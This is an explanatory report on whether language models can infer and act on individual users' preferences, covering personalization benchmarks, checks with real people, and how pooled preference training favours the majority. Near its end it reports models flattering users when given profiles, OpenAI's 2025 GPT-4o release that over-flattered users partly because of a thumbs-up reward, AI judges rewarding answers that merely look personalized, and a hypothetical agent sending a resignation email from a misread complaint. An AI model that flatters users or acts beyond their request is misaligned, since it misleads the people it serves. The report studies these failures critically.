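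The evidence for differences between groups of users is stronger. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) found that Arena votes agree much more when they are grouped by language, so some of the apparent noise in the overall ranking comes from mixing groups with different preferences. Knowing that someone speaks Arabic, for example, helps a model predict their preferences if they share the tastes of other Arabic speakers, but not if their tastes are unusual for that group.

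Most Arena users have cast too few votes for a model to learn their individual tastes. According to *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026), the January 2024 data contained 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. Fitting a single Bradley–Terry ranking to such data treats every difference between users as noise. Developers do much the same when they train a reward model on pooled choices.

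## Asking people what they want and using the answer

A chatbot that has no record of someone's past choices can still ask what they want. But it has to ask about the right things, understand the replies and adjust its answer accordingly. Models from 2024 and 2025 asked simulated users very few questions, and the answers they then gave often suited those users less well than a generic answer.

### Questioning a simulated user

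The main evidence comes from *PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025), which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. The researchers took 100 problems from each of ten existing tests of maths, logic, science, medicine and social understanding, and paired each problem with ten invented users. Every problem has a correct answer, but the users want it explained in different ways. Someone worried about a symptom may want reassurance in plain words, while a medical student revising for an exam may want the technical terms.

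Language models invented the 100 users. Each has a background, some areas of expertise and a personality based on the "Big Five" traits that psychologists use, such as extraversion. For each problem, the user also has a few weighted preferences about the explanation, such as whether it uses analogies or jargon. The preferences and their weights can change from one problem to the next, so the same person may want jargon when studying and plain words in an emergency.

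The model being tested sees none of this. It can use up to five turns to question the user before it answers. Another model plays the user, who replies truthfully but volunteers nothing. A judge model then grades the answer from 1 to 5 on each preference, and the overall score is

alignment = Σⱼ *w*ⱼ × *g*ⱼ,

where *g*ⱼ is the grade for preference *j* and *w*ⱼ is its weight. The weights add up to 1. Suppose Alice gives reassurance a weight of 0.7 and plain language 0.3. An answer with grades of 2 and 4 scores 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 4 = 2.6.

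Each model also answers every problem in two other ways. It writes a generic answer without knowing anything about the user, and another answer after seeing the full list of preferences. Li and colleagues use these as the two ends of a scale:

normalized score = 100 × (after questions − generic) / (with full list − generic).

If Alice's generic answer scores 2.6, the answer after questions scores 3.3 and the answer with the full list scores 4.7, the normalized score is 100 × 0.7 / 2.1 ≈ 33, meaning the model has closed a third of the gap. But if the model learns that she wants reassurance and adds some, it may also add jargon that the generic answer didn't have. If the new answer is graded 3 for reassurance and 1 for jargon, it scores 2.4, and the normalized score is about −10.

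The generic answer shows what the model would have given the user by default. Without this baseline, a model would get credit for satisfying users who already like how it normally explains things.

### How much asking helped

Across the 21 models and ten tests, 61 of the 210 normalized scores (29.0%) were below zero, meaning that the answers after questioning suited users less well than the generic ones. Six of the 61 were within one point of zero and could easily be due to chance, but 23 were below −10.

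The positive scores were mostly small. The average of all 210 scores was about 7, so asking questions closed about 7% of the gap between a generic answer and one written with full knowledge of the user's preferences. The best score was 40, for Gemini 2.0 Flash on AIME, a set of competition maths problems, and the worst was −50, for OpenAI's o3 on a logic test.

An earlier workshop version of *PrefDisco* put the share of combinations with worse-than-generic answers at 42.6%, compared with 29.0% in the final version. The workshop version covered one more model, 22 in all, but dropping one can't explain the change. If all 22 took the ten tests, about 94 of 220 combinations had negative scores, and removing one model would leave at least 84 of 210, or 40%. Both versions give the same figures for how personalization affected accuracy in maths and in social reasoning, which suggests that the team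 changed how it scored preferences rather than how the models answered. The final figure is the one to use, but it probably depends a good deal on the details of the scoring.

One of those details is that a language model chose which preferences the benchmark treats as relevant to each problem. Three people checked its choices on 20 scenarios, each with ten features labelled relevant and ten labelled irrelevant. The labels seem to have matched the majority of them only 61.5% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Some answers may therefore have lost points for ignoring preferences that a real user wouldn't have cared about.

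### Few questions and more wrong answers

The models asked an average of only 1.42 or 1.48 questions (Li and colleagues report both figures), although the test did not penalize asking more. Asking more questions correlated with better alignment (0.445), but each additional question was associated with a much smaller gain for Claude models than for Gemini or OpenAI models.

Making models ask more questions doesn't always help. When Li and colleagues forced models to ask two, four or eight questions, alignment improved on social problems but got worse on maths and science. The models may have asked unhelpful questions on those subjects or used the replies badly.

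Personalizing also made the models less accurate. They got 65.2% of problems right with generic answers, 61.8% when they had the full list of preferences and 60.1% after asking questions. About two thirds of the loss came from having to satisfy the preferences, and the rest came from the conversation. Accuracy fell by 12.1% on AIME, even though AIME had the highest average alignment score of the ten tests, meaning that the models' explanations there best matched what people wanted.

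Li and colleagues suspect that training on maths problems teaches models a narrow set of successful methods, so they do badly when a user needs a different one, such as a solution without calculus. They didn't test this explanation. The models they tested are at least a year old, and the preferences are all about how to explain something. Models might be better or worse at asking about preferences for what to get, such as a nineteen-hour layover.

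### Learning from what people do

People don't always think to mention what they want, so an assistant may have to work it out by watching them. *Inferring the Unspoken* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests this in simulated homes. The model gets three recordings of someone doing household tasks, then an instruction such as "prepare an apple" in a different room. The recordings might show that this person always washes fruit before cutting it, but they also show other habits, so the model has to work out which one matters for the new task.

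The main tests cover 135 simple preferences, such as whether food goes in the fridge or a cupboard, and 80 preferences about the order in which to do several tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro watched video of the recordings, at one frame per second. The other leading models read exact written logs of what the person did. The table shows how often each named the right preference, with and without the recordings:

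| Model | Simple, without | Simple, with | Order, without | Order, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (video) | 32% | 63% | 14% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (logs) | 82% | 90% | 18% | 77% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (logs) | 84% | 91% | 19% | 76% |
| GPT-5.5 (logs) | 82% | 92% | 19% | 78% |

Gemini had to work out from video what the person was doing, which was a harder task than the others had, so the gap between them doesn't show that Gemini is worse at understanding people.

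GPT-5.5 correctly named 82% of the simple preferences without any evidence about the person, so most of these preferences must be what common sense would suggest. Its score of 92% with the recordings therefore mainly measures common sense, although the recordings did cut its errors from 18% to 8%. Common sense helps little with predicting the order of tasks, where the recordings raised the score from 19% to 78%. That rise is much better evidence that the model learned something about the individual.

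Telling Gemini the person's preference nearly solved the simple tasks. Xu and colleagues counted the steps they would have to add, remove or replace to correct each plan. For simple preferences, Gemini's plans were off by 8.7 steps on average when it planned straight from the recordings, 4.3 when it first wrote down the preference it had inferred, and 0.2 when the researchers told it the true preference. For preferences about order, the figures were 24.5, 12.6 and 10.2. Gemini struggled to plan a long series of tasks even when it was told the true preference.

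Much of the improvement came just from telling models to work out the preference before planning, even if they didn't write it down. Gemini also seemed to link preferences to the room where it learned them. It named 68% of the preferences about order when the new task was in the same room as the recordings, compared with 52% in a different room.

### Remembering a preference and using it

Once a user has revealed a preference, the model has to apply it later without being told to. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) tests this with a benchmark called PrefEval. In one example, a user says they don't like jazz and later asks what to do in New Orleans. The researchers wrote each question so that a generic answer would probably go against the user's preference.

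After ten turns of unrelated conversation, most of the models followed the preference in fewer than 10% of their answers. They could sometimes still use it if reminded. On questions about restaurants, GPT-4o followed 7% of preferences without a reminder and 98% when the prompt reminded it to consider what the user had said. After 300 turns, it followed only 23% with the same reminder. These are old models, and a newer one, o3, followed 71% after ten turns without a reminder.

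Models followed preferences less often when users had only implied them. With no unrelated conversation between the preference and the request, the six models that Zhao and colleagues studied most closely followed 62–80% of preferences that users had stated outright, 26–41% of those shown by accepting or rejecting suggestions, and 19–40% of those mentioned in passing. With a reminder, they followed at least 82% of all three kinds.

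Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Natural Personalization*, compared four ways of revealing a preference. Their benchmark, RealPref, has 100 invented users with 13 preferences each. A user who prefers dance classes to the gym might reveal it like this:

| How the user reveals it | Example |
|---|---|
| Direct statement | Says that they prefer dance classes to the gym |
| Mention in context | Says so while discussing their weekly routine |
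| Implied by style | Wonders how anyone can face a treadmill every day |
| Implied by experience | Plans to try the gym, later complains about it, and later still says that a dance class feels great |

Claude Sonnet 4 graded the models' answers on whether they showed awareness of the preference, fitted it and were useful. The grades fell as the clues became less direct, most clearly for GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. The other five models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, did worse overall, and how the user expressed the preference affected them less. Guo and colleagues suggest that these models made little attempt to follow preferences when writing freely, so a clearer clue hardly helped.

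Grades also fell as the conversation grew from about 2,000 tokens to 142,000. At 142,000 tokens, they fell further when the researchers moved much of the irrelevant conversation to the end, putting more of it between the clues and the question.

Multiple-choice questions made the models look better than they were. If a user dislikes something, the three wrong options all contain it, so a model can find the right option by picking the odd one out. Models scored well above the 25% expected from guessing on these questions, but their scores were generally much closer to chance (50%) when Guo and colleagues showed one option at a time and asked whether it suited the user.

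Remembering more about a person doesn't guarantee that a model will give answers the person likes. *LikeBench* (Rahman and Sun, 2025) had a simulated user rate models during a series of conversations. Qwen3 recalled 93% of facts about users, and its profiles of them held more than twice as many facts as DeepSeek R1's. DeepSeek R1 recalled 86%, but its likability score was 28% higher.

### Do the tests score unusual preferences separately?

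PrefDisco, PrefEval, RealPref and the household test all give average scores that mix common and uncommon preferences.

RealPref comes closest to focusing on unusual preferences. Guo and colleagues had GPT-4.1 generate the preferences and told it to avoid popular or obvious ones and include some unconventional ones, such as enjoying fast food late at night. But the preferences also had to fit the user's profile, and the results weren't always unusual. One sample user prefers herbal tea and fresh fruit to sugary drinks and packaged sweets.

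The part of RealPref that tests whether models can extend a known preference to a new subject may reward stereotyping. In one example, a woman likes street food, quirky hotels and unconventional make-up, and the inference counted as correct is that she dislikes blockbuster films. Plenty of people with those tastes love blockbusters. A model that infers she dislikes them is relying on an idea of what unconventional people are like, which Guo and colleagues' own rules for these inferences forbid.

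The exception is the PersonaMem-v2 benchmark, on which Jiang and colleagues found that models did worse on preferences that went against a stereotype. *SubtleMemory* (2026) lists the preferences of one of its users, who seems to have a Nigerian background. The stereotypical ones include jollof rice and Nigerian holiday celebrations. The anti-stereotypical ones include Nordic detective series and quiet coffee shops instead of loud social events. Many people like quiet coffee shops, even if that goes against a stereotype of Nigerians, so the lower score doesn't tell us how models handle tastes that few people share.

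*APM* (2026) deals with stereotypes differently, by linking users' traits to their preferences at random. A lawyer in this test is no more likely than anyone else to want a formal tone, so a model can learn what the user wants only from the conversation. The test covers style preferences, such as tone and length, but researchers could use the same method for food or travel.

Researchers could also learn more from the existing tests. In the household test, they could score only the preferences that a model guesses wrong without seeing the recordings. In PrefDisco, they could check whether asking questions helped the users whose generic answers scored badly, since those users' wishes differ most from the model's default. They would need to generate a second generic answer as the baseline, because some of the first answers scored low by chance, and a new answer would tend to score higher even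 if the model asked nothing.

### When a question is worth the user's effort

Answering questions takes effort, so a chatbot that asked about everything would annoy people. *When to Ask a Question* (Park, Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) uses a simple mathematical model to work out how many questions are worth asking.

Suppose an assistant is planning a trip that involves ten yes-or-no choices. There are two types of traveller, one who generally prefers expensive activities and one who generally prefers cheap ones. On each choice, a traveller departs from their type with probability *p*. The assistant knows how common the two types are but not which type it is dealing with. It can ask about *k* of the choices and must guess the rest. If it gets *B* of them wrong, the traveller's benefit is

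*U* = 10 − *k* − *B*,

so answering a question is as much of a nuisance as one wrong guess.

Suppose 90% of travellers are the expensive type and *p* is 0.1. If the assistant asks nothing, its best policy is to always choose the expensive option. It will be right on nine of the ten choices for a typical majority traveller, but only one for a typical minority traveller.

Now suppose it asks about one choice and assumes the traveller's other nine preferences fit the same type as the answer. Each guess is right if the traveller followed their type on both the choice it asked about and the one it guessed, or departed from it on both. The probability of this is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. The expected benefit is 10 − 1 − 9 × 0.18 = 7.38, whichever type the traveller is.

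| | Majority traveller (90%) | Minority traveller (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask nothing | 9 | 1 | 8.2 |
| Ask one question | 7.38 | 7.38 | 7.38 |

The question helps each minority traveller far more than it harms each majority traveller, but the average falls because there are nine times as many majority travellers. With these numbers, a question raises the average only if the minority makes up more than about 20% of travellers. Even if answering were only 0.3 times as bad as a wrong guess, asking would give an average of 8.08, still below 8.2.

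Park and colleagues prove that, for some numbers of choices and minority sizes, asking nothing gives the best average result no matter how closely people stick to their type. They note that this systematically under-serves the minority. A chatbot tuned to please the average user may therefore ask too few questions to serve people with uncommon preferences, even if it draws perfect conclusions from the answers it gets.

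Giving more weight to the worst-off users can change how many questions an assistant should ask. Park and colleagues tested this on 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. They assumed that each person liked only their top two and that asking a question was 0.3 times as bad as guessing wrong. Four questions gave the best average result. As the researchers gave the worst-off users more weight, the best number rose to nine and then to ten, at which point the assistant asks about all ten kinds.

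More concern for equality doesn't always justify more questions, though. In the theoretical model, where a question is as bad as a wrong guess, asking about all ten choices leaves everyone with a benefit of zero. A moderate concern for equality can raise the best number of questions, but an extreme concern brings it back down to zero. So the sushi result depends on each question being a fairly small burden.

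In the model, everyone also minds questions equally, and the assistant has to decide in advance how many to ask. In practice, a chatbot could make its best guess and invite corrections, which would take most users very little effort. It could also let people choose how many questions it asks, since someone who is used to getting the wrong thing may be glad to answer several.

### A check against real people

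Nearly all the results above come from simulated users. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, used 550 real conversations between 50 people and ChatGPT, from a public collection called WildChat. Three paid raters judged the models' work at each of three steps:

| Step | Judgements | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Work out facts about the user | 5,949 | An additional 22% of facts were doubtful or wrong with real conversations, compared with simulated ones |
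| Choose which facts matter for a new request | 11,919 | Raters chose about 20% of the facts, models 40–60% |
| Write a personalized answer | 1,101 | Raters found 54.6% of answers no better than generic ones |

Most of the faults in the first step were unsupported guesses of the kind described earlier, such as concluding from a single translation request that someone is learning French.

In the second step, the models agreed with each other more than the people did. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the average was 0.60 between two models, 0.43 between two people and 0.30 between a model and a person. So when several AI judges give the same verdict, they may just share a mistake. Only 27% of the facts that a small model, Qwen3-4B, called relevant were relevant according to most of the raters. Training the model on the raters' choices raised this to 61%.

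For the third step, five models each wrote a generic answer and a personalized one. They received only the facts that most raters had judged relevant, so mistakes in the second step can't explain the results. The raters saw the two answers in random order and scored them from 1, for strongly preferring the generic answer, to 5, for strongly preferring the personalized one. The same five models also acted as judges:

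| Judge | Average score (3 is neutral) | Correlation with people's scores |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3.18 | – |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.41 | 0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.43 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 3.49 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.52 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.02 | 0.38 |

The people saw only a slight advantage in personalized answers. The 54.6% includes ties, so it doesn't mean most personalized answers were worse. Personalized answers from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored slightly above neutral, while those from Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 scored below it. The AI judges rated the advantage two to six times as large as the people did.

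Zhang and colleagues also conclude that AI judges are poor at telling which answers people prefer, but the evidence is weaker. The raters' scores correlated with each other at only 0.33, and the best AI judges matched the raters' average about as well as one rater matched another. Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 did clearly worse.

Some AI judges seem to reward the appearance of personalization. Several of the open-weight models gave higher scores to answers that mentioned a fact about the user, with phrases like "Given your interest in machine learning". Such phrases made almost no difference to how people judged the answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave answers containing them lower scores. The models that mentioned facts about the user most often in their own answers also tended to reward such mentions most as judges, although with only five models this could be partly chance.

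The raters were not the users, which is a serious limitation. They used a list of facts to judge what a stranger would like, and an answer that suits someone with unusual tastes may look odd to three other people. The users themselves might have liked the personalized answers more, although the 87 people who compared answers to their own questions in the experiment described earlier didn't prefer the personalized ones either.

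These findings give reason to doubt high scores from simulated users. If PrefDisco's AI judges also favour answers that look personalized, more than 29% of combinations may actually have done worse than generic answers. But those judges graded answers against specific preferences instead of comparing two answers overall, so the size of the error may be quite different. One of RealPref's three grades directly rewards answers for mentioning the user's preference, which real people didn't seem to value.

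Comparisons within a test are safer when the same judge grades both sets of answers, because a general bias towards personalized answers should affect both about equally. RealPref's finding that indirect clues are harder to use than direct ones therefore probably holds for real users too. The difficulty may be greater with real people, because a simulated user has a definite preference on every point and reports it accurately when asked. A real traveller may not know whether they want a long stopover until they see what there is to do in Istanbul.

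## What this means for training on human preferences

Companies train their chatbots partly on people's choices between answers. If this training merges everyone's choices into a single score, it can teach a model to give everyone the popular answer, even when the model could have worked out that a particular user wants something else.

### From choices to a reward

People first compare pairs of answers and pick the one they like better. Developers then fit a reward model, which reads an answer and gives it a score *r*. The usual way to link scores to choices is the Bradley–Terry method described earlier, which for two answers gives

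P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)).

Fitting the model means adjusting the scores until they make the observed choices as probable as possible. Suppose 100 people compare a short answer, A, with a longer one that explains every step, B, and 80 of them choose A. If P is the probability that the model gives to A, the logarithm of the probability of all 100 choices is

80 ln P + 20 ln(1 − P).

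This is highest when P is 0.8, which requires a reward gap of ln(0.8 / 0.2) ≈ 1.39.

Developers next train the language model to write answers that get a high reward. A model that maximizes this reward gives everyone A, including the 20 people who wanted B. If it correctly infers that someone wants B and provides it, it gets 1.39 less reward than it would for A. So the training penalizes the model for acting on an unusual desire.

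Developers usually also penalize the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. If the model was equally likely to give either answer at first and the penalty has strength λ, the best odds of A to B are e^(1.39/λ). With λ = 1 the odds are 4 to 1, so the model gives A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time. Because it gives B at random rather than to the people who want it, only 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of people get the answer they prefer, compared with 80% if everyone gets A. With λ = 0.1 the odds are about a million to one, so almost everyone gets A.

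A single reward model can still allow for some differences between people, because its input includes the conversation as well as the answer. If a user writes that they get lost when someone skips a step, most raters will prefer the answer that includes every step in that conversation, and the reward model can learn to score it higher too. Problems arise when raters don't see clues to what the user wants, for example because they are in last month's conversations, or when raters see them but judge by their own taste.

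### What a single score hides

A gap of 1.39 can result from very different populations:

| What people want | How often they choose the other answer by mistake | Choices for A |
|---|---|---|
| 80% want A and 20% want B | Never | 80% |
| 87.5% want A and 12.5% want B | 10% of the time | 80% |
| Everyone wants A | 20% of the time | 80% |

Giving everyone A is ideal in the last population but fails a fifth of the people in the first. As with Anna's disagreements, telling these populations apart requires repeated judgements from the same people.

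In 2023, Siththaranjan and colleagues studied reward models trained without information that affects people's choices, such as who the rater is. They called this missing information "hidden context" and proved that standard training then ranks answers by the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by how often it beats the others on average.

The winner under this rule isn't always the majority's favourite. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C, from best to worst, and 40% rank them B, C, A. If raters compare every pair equally often, A wins 60% of its comparisons. B wins 40% of its comparisons with A and all of its comparisons with C, for an average of 70%. B therefore gets the highest reward, even though 60% of raters like A best. If the developers had left out C, which no rater ranks first, A would have won.

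The choices also give little information about how much each answer matters to people. If 80% of people slightly prefer a recipe without a nut warning, and 20% have an allergy and badly need the warning, a reward model that counts each choice equally will score the recipe without the warning higher.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed that the reward model estimate a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. A wide range shows that people may disagree about the answer, but it doesn't show which users want it, which a chatbot needs to know to serve them differently.

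### Rewards that depend on the user

A user-specific reward model gives the same answer different scores for different people. In the middle row of the table above, where people choose what they want 90% of the time, A's score minus B's would be ln(0.9 / 0.1) ≈ 2.20 for someone who wants A and −2.20 for someone who wants B. A language model that maximizes this reward gives each person the answer they want.

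The system has to work out which kind of person a new user is. Before the user chooses anything, the chance that they want B is 12.5%. If they choose a step-by-step answer over a short one, that rises to 56%, and a second such choice raises it to 92%. Two choices are enough here because they are reliable and directly related to whether the user wants B. With weaker clues, the system has to follow the break-even rule explained earlier.

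Researchers have tried several ways to build such models since 2024, as Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026), in *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, recount. Some learn a list of numbers that summarizes each user. Others compare each user with a few typical users, or look for a starting point from which the reward model can quickly adapt to someone new. Another approach adds up a few shared reward functions with different weights for each user:

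*r*_user(answer) = *w*₁ × *r*₁(answer) + *w*₂ × *r*₂(answer) + …

If *r*₁ rewards brevity and *r*₂ rewards warmth, this formula can describe someone who wants long, cold answers, however rare that combination is, but not someone who mainly wants historical anecdotes, because neither function rewards them. Sharing information between users therefore works better for unusual mixtures of common tastes than for tastes that hardly anyone has.

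### Learning a student's taste from 24 choices

Puech and colleagues tested a user-specific method on simulated students who ask a maths tutor 24 questions each. The tutor can answer in six styles, such as a rigorous proof, a worked example or a series of leading questions. For every question, the system picks two styles, and the student chooses between the two answers. The system learns only which styles to show, without retraining the language model.

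The CODuel method describes each student with seven numbers. Six measure how much the student likes each style, and the seventh measures how closely their choices follow another model's assessment of which style suits the question. A Bradley–Terry formula turns these numbers into the probability of each choice, and the system updates its estimates after every choice.

After each student leaves, CODuel updates its estimate of the whole population, including how much students differ from each other, and uses it as the starting guess for the next student. It also reserves some probability for a student unlike any it has seen. After *n* students, that probability is at least 20 / (20 + *n*), which is 50% after 20 students and about 5% after 350. CODuel uses the population estimate only while that estimate predicts choices better than learning about each student from scratch.

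The score measures how close the system comes to showing the two answers a student would like best. Suppose a student values the six answers at 1.0, 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. Showing the third and fourth gives a total of 1.4 instead of 1.9, a loss of 0.5. Random pairs would lose 0.6 on average, so the system has removed about 17% of that loss. A score of 0 means the system does no better than random pairs, and 100 means it always shows the best two.

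Puech and colleagues used three groups of 350 students each. One group had eight hand-written characters, each used 43 or 44 times, such as an engineer with a deadline and a historian who liked being asked questions. Each "Composite" student had a different combination of seven ordinary traits, such as preferred length and tone. Each "Quirky" student had such a combination plus two of ten quirks, such as disliking numbered lists or wanting British spelling.

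| Method | Hand-written | Composite | Quirky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same two styles for everyone | 5 | 17 | 22 |
| Learn about each student from scratch | 30 | 27 | 28 |
| Start from the average student (HierTS) | 23 | 37 | 38 |
| Best competing method | 33 | 38 | 38 |
| CODuel | 48 | 44 | 46 |
| Best possible with CODuel's kind of description | 85 | 81 | 82 |

CODuel did best in all three groups, and its scores for Composite and Quirky students were nearly the same. These scores don't show that it can learn quirks, because it can only choose among six styles, none of which is defined by British spelling or historical asides. A student who dislikes numbered lists might avoid the step-by-step style, and the system could learn that. But a wish for British spelling hardly affects the score if all six answers use American spelling. The quirks also aren't very rare, since a fifth of the Quirky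 students have each one.

The HierTS results are more informative about falling back on the norm, because this method starts from an estimate of the average student. That helped with the Composite and Quirky groups, but with the hand-written students it did worse than learning about each one from scratch. Puech and colleagues suggest that, because the hand-written students differed more sharply from each other, the average pulled the system's guesses towards tastes that didn't fit. CODuel also did worse when they made it assume that all students were close to the average. A system therefore needs to learn how much people vary as well as what they typically want.

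CODuel's average combines very different scores, including 61 for the historian and only 29 for a student retaking the course. The historian preferred the same style on 97% of questions, which probably made their preferences easier to learn. The retaking student needed either more than a few choices or a different set of styles.

GPT-6 Luna played all the students, so these results are weak evidence of how satisfied real students would be. Two of the researchers judged 204 of the same comparisons and agreed with GPT-6 Luna about 74% of the time, slightly more often than they agreed with each other. When a different model played the students, CODuel still did best, scoring 59, 55 and 53.

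### Letting people correct the inference

A choice often has several possible explanations. A traveller who picks a cheap flight with a long stopover may like the price, the stopover or the departure time. In *From Weights to Words* (July 2026), Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas present a method that puts inferences about people's reasons into words and lets people correct them. They point out that a standard Bradley–Terry model treats every difference between two options as an equally plausible reason for the choice, whereas people find some reasons more plausible than others. If a student picks Brown University over Penn State, we suppose that they like small classes rather than names near the start of the alphabet.

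In this method, a language model lists reasons to choose each option in many pairs and condenses them into a few dimensions. For films, these include emotional depth, action and humour. The system then scores every option on these dimensions and learns how much weight a person gives each one.

Wojtowicz and colleagues tried this with 450 people who judged moral dilemmas and 449 who chose films. Everyone made 20 choices. Some participants also saw three inferences after each choice, for instance that they like emotional films. They could either keep or remove each inference, or change its strength on a five-step scale from "skip" to "love". The table shows how many percentage points each step added to the accuracy of predictions about their other choices:

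| Change to the method | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Use the named dimensions instead of random ones | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Also let people keep or remove inferences | +4.5 | −0.7 (could be chance) |
| Also let people change their strength | +2.3 | +2.6 |

Corrections helped most when the system had data on only a few choices, and their advantage faded as it got more. Someone with an unusual taste most needs corrections at that early stage, because the system has little other evidence to counter its predictions.

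People also preferred the profiles that included their corrections, even for films, where keeping or removing inferences didn't improve the predictions. So a user's approval is weak evidence that a profile is accurate. People may like a profile because they helped write it.

This is better evidence than a simulation because the participants were real, but Wojtowicz and colleagues didn't score unusual tastes separately. Their dimensions also come from reasons that a language model identifies as plausible, so someone who chooses films shot in their home town could remove every wrong inference and still have no way to enter the right one. A text box where users could give their own reasons would help if the system could turn those reasons into new dimensions.

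### Three explanations of failure

When a model offers the cheap flight to the traveller who loves stopovers, it may have failed to infer what the traveller wants, or inferred it but failed to act on it. Either failure could have arisen because training never rewarded the model for serving individuals.

Some tests can show whether the problem lies in inferring or acting:

| Test | Model can't infer the desire | Model infers it but doesn't act |
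|---|---|---|
| Ask what the traveller wants | Wrong answer | Right answer |
| State the desire in the prompt | Offers the stopover | Often still offers the cheap flight |
| Decode the model's estimate from its internal activity | Estimate is no better than its choices | Estimate is better than its choices |

The earlier experiments suggest that models fail for different reasons in different tasks. With a reminder, GPT-4o followed nearly all restaurant preferences, so it had mostly failed to use what it had read. In the household test, Gemini planned simple tasks almost perfectly once it knew the person's preference, so its main problem there was inferring the preference.

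To test whether the training reward explains the failure, researchers could train one copy of a model to predict each person's own choices and another to predict the majority's choices on the same questions. They would then test both on new people whose tastes differ from the majority's. If only the first copy improves, the lack of a reward for predicting individual choices probably explains much of the failure. The small Gemma model's improvement on the flight task after training on users' true choices fits this explanation.

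But training can also teach a model a new skill. If a few examples are enough, and the improvement carries over from flights to food, the model probably already had most of the ability. If it needs thousands of examples and improves only on flights, it more likely learned the skill from the training. Wojtowicz and colleagues' experiment suggests that language models have learned a good deal that ordinary training on choices doesn't use, since they can name sensible reasons for a choice when asked. However, a model that can explain why people usually choose a film may still be unable to infer why a particular person chose it.

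### Whether better inference is desirable

The case for better inference is strongest for people whom a model's default response serves badly. In *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment*, Street (2024) argues that inferring intentions could help models with vague requests. Someone who asks for help with a tax return may want an adviser, help filling in the form or an explanation of how taxes work. Inferring each user's intentions could partly counteract training that generalizes from thousands of people's feedback.

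Street also sets out several risks. A model might mistake a complaint about a boss for a wish to resign, and an agent with access to the user's email could send a resignation letter. Better inference would reduce this risk but could make others worse. A system that knows what someone wants can more easily sell them things or sway their vote. It could also please them now at the expense of their longer-term goals, for instance by never challenging their political views when they want to choose the best candidate. And a model should refuse to serve some desires, such as a desire to hurt someone, however well it understands them. Street mostly argues that these harms could happen, rather than measuring how often they do.

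*Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* provides some measurements. The researchers gave 13 models questions with and without a profile of the user. For requests for advice, they measured what share of the options useful to that user the models mentioned. For questions that called for a neutral view, or in which the user was clearly at fault, another model scored how well the answers resisted flattery:

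| Model | Useful options, no profile | Useful options, profile | Resistance to flattery, no profile | Resistance to flattery, profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87% | 34% | 76 | 10 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 87% | 47% | 100 | 65 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86% | 40% | 49 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71% | 37% | 55 | 1 |

When the researchers reversed a preference in the profile, 95% of the answers they checked switched to the opposite side. The models could clearly act on a stated preference, but they did so in cases where they should have stayed neutral.

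The loss of options is harder to judge. Someone who wants three good suggestions may be happier with a short list that fits them than with everything that could be useful. But if the model has misunderstood the person, a short list may leave out the option they wanted, and they may never learn that it exists. This risk matters most for people with unusual tastes.

Asking the models to first consider whether they needed the personal information helped only partly. When GPT-5.4-mini was given a profile and past conversations, its share of useful options rose from 39% to 45%, and its resistance to flattery rose from 20 to 48. Both remained far below their levels without personal information.

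Rewarding a model for pleasing each user could make flattery worse. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users excessively. *SpecEval* (2025) recounts that OpenAI attributed this partly to an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People may give a thumbs-up because they got the flight they wanted, which satisfies a desire, or because the chatbot praised a bad idea, which endorses a belief that may be false. A reward based only on approval doesn't distinguish between these cases, and if it were tailored to each user, the model would learn which users enjoy being flattered.

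A developer can reduce this risk by using a person's choices to learn what they want, while judging factual accuracy the same way for everyone. For tutoring, Puech and colleagues also recommend measuring what students learn, since the style students like may not teach them best. They also recommend letting students see and change the style the system has chosen. But better inference may not make users happier, since real people saw little advantage in personalized answers.

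### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public description of how it wants its models to behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that under the version of 29 October 2026, models should understand people's intentions and values as well as interpret specific instructions, so that they can use good judgement in situations the instructions don't cover.

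OpenAI regards instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value. On this view, a traveller who asks for the cheapest flight should get it, even if they have chosen long stopovers before. If they only ask for a flight to Singapore, the model should consider their earlier bookings. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that a new subsection of the Model Spec explains how conversations, memories and other evidence should inform a model's understanding of someone's preferences. Users direct the model's work, but only within limits that OpenAI and the application's developer have set.

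The new version also asks models to follow relevant social norms by default. This supports keeping jokes out of a letter to the tax office, but it could conflict with a guest's wish to decline a cigarette. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that OpenAI also dropped most of its detailed style rules so that models can follow users' preferences more closely. That makes it more important for models to infer those preferences correctly. A reward model that pooled everyone's choices without seeing the clues would work against this aim whenever a user wanted something unusual.

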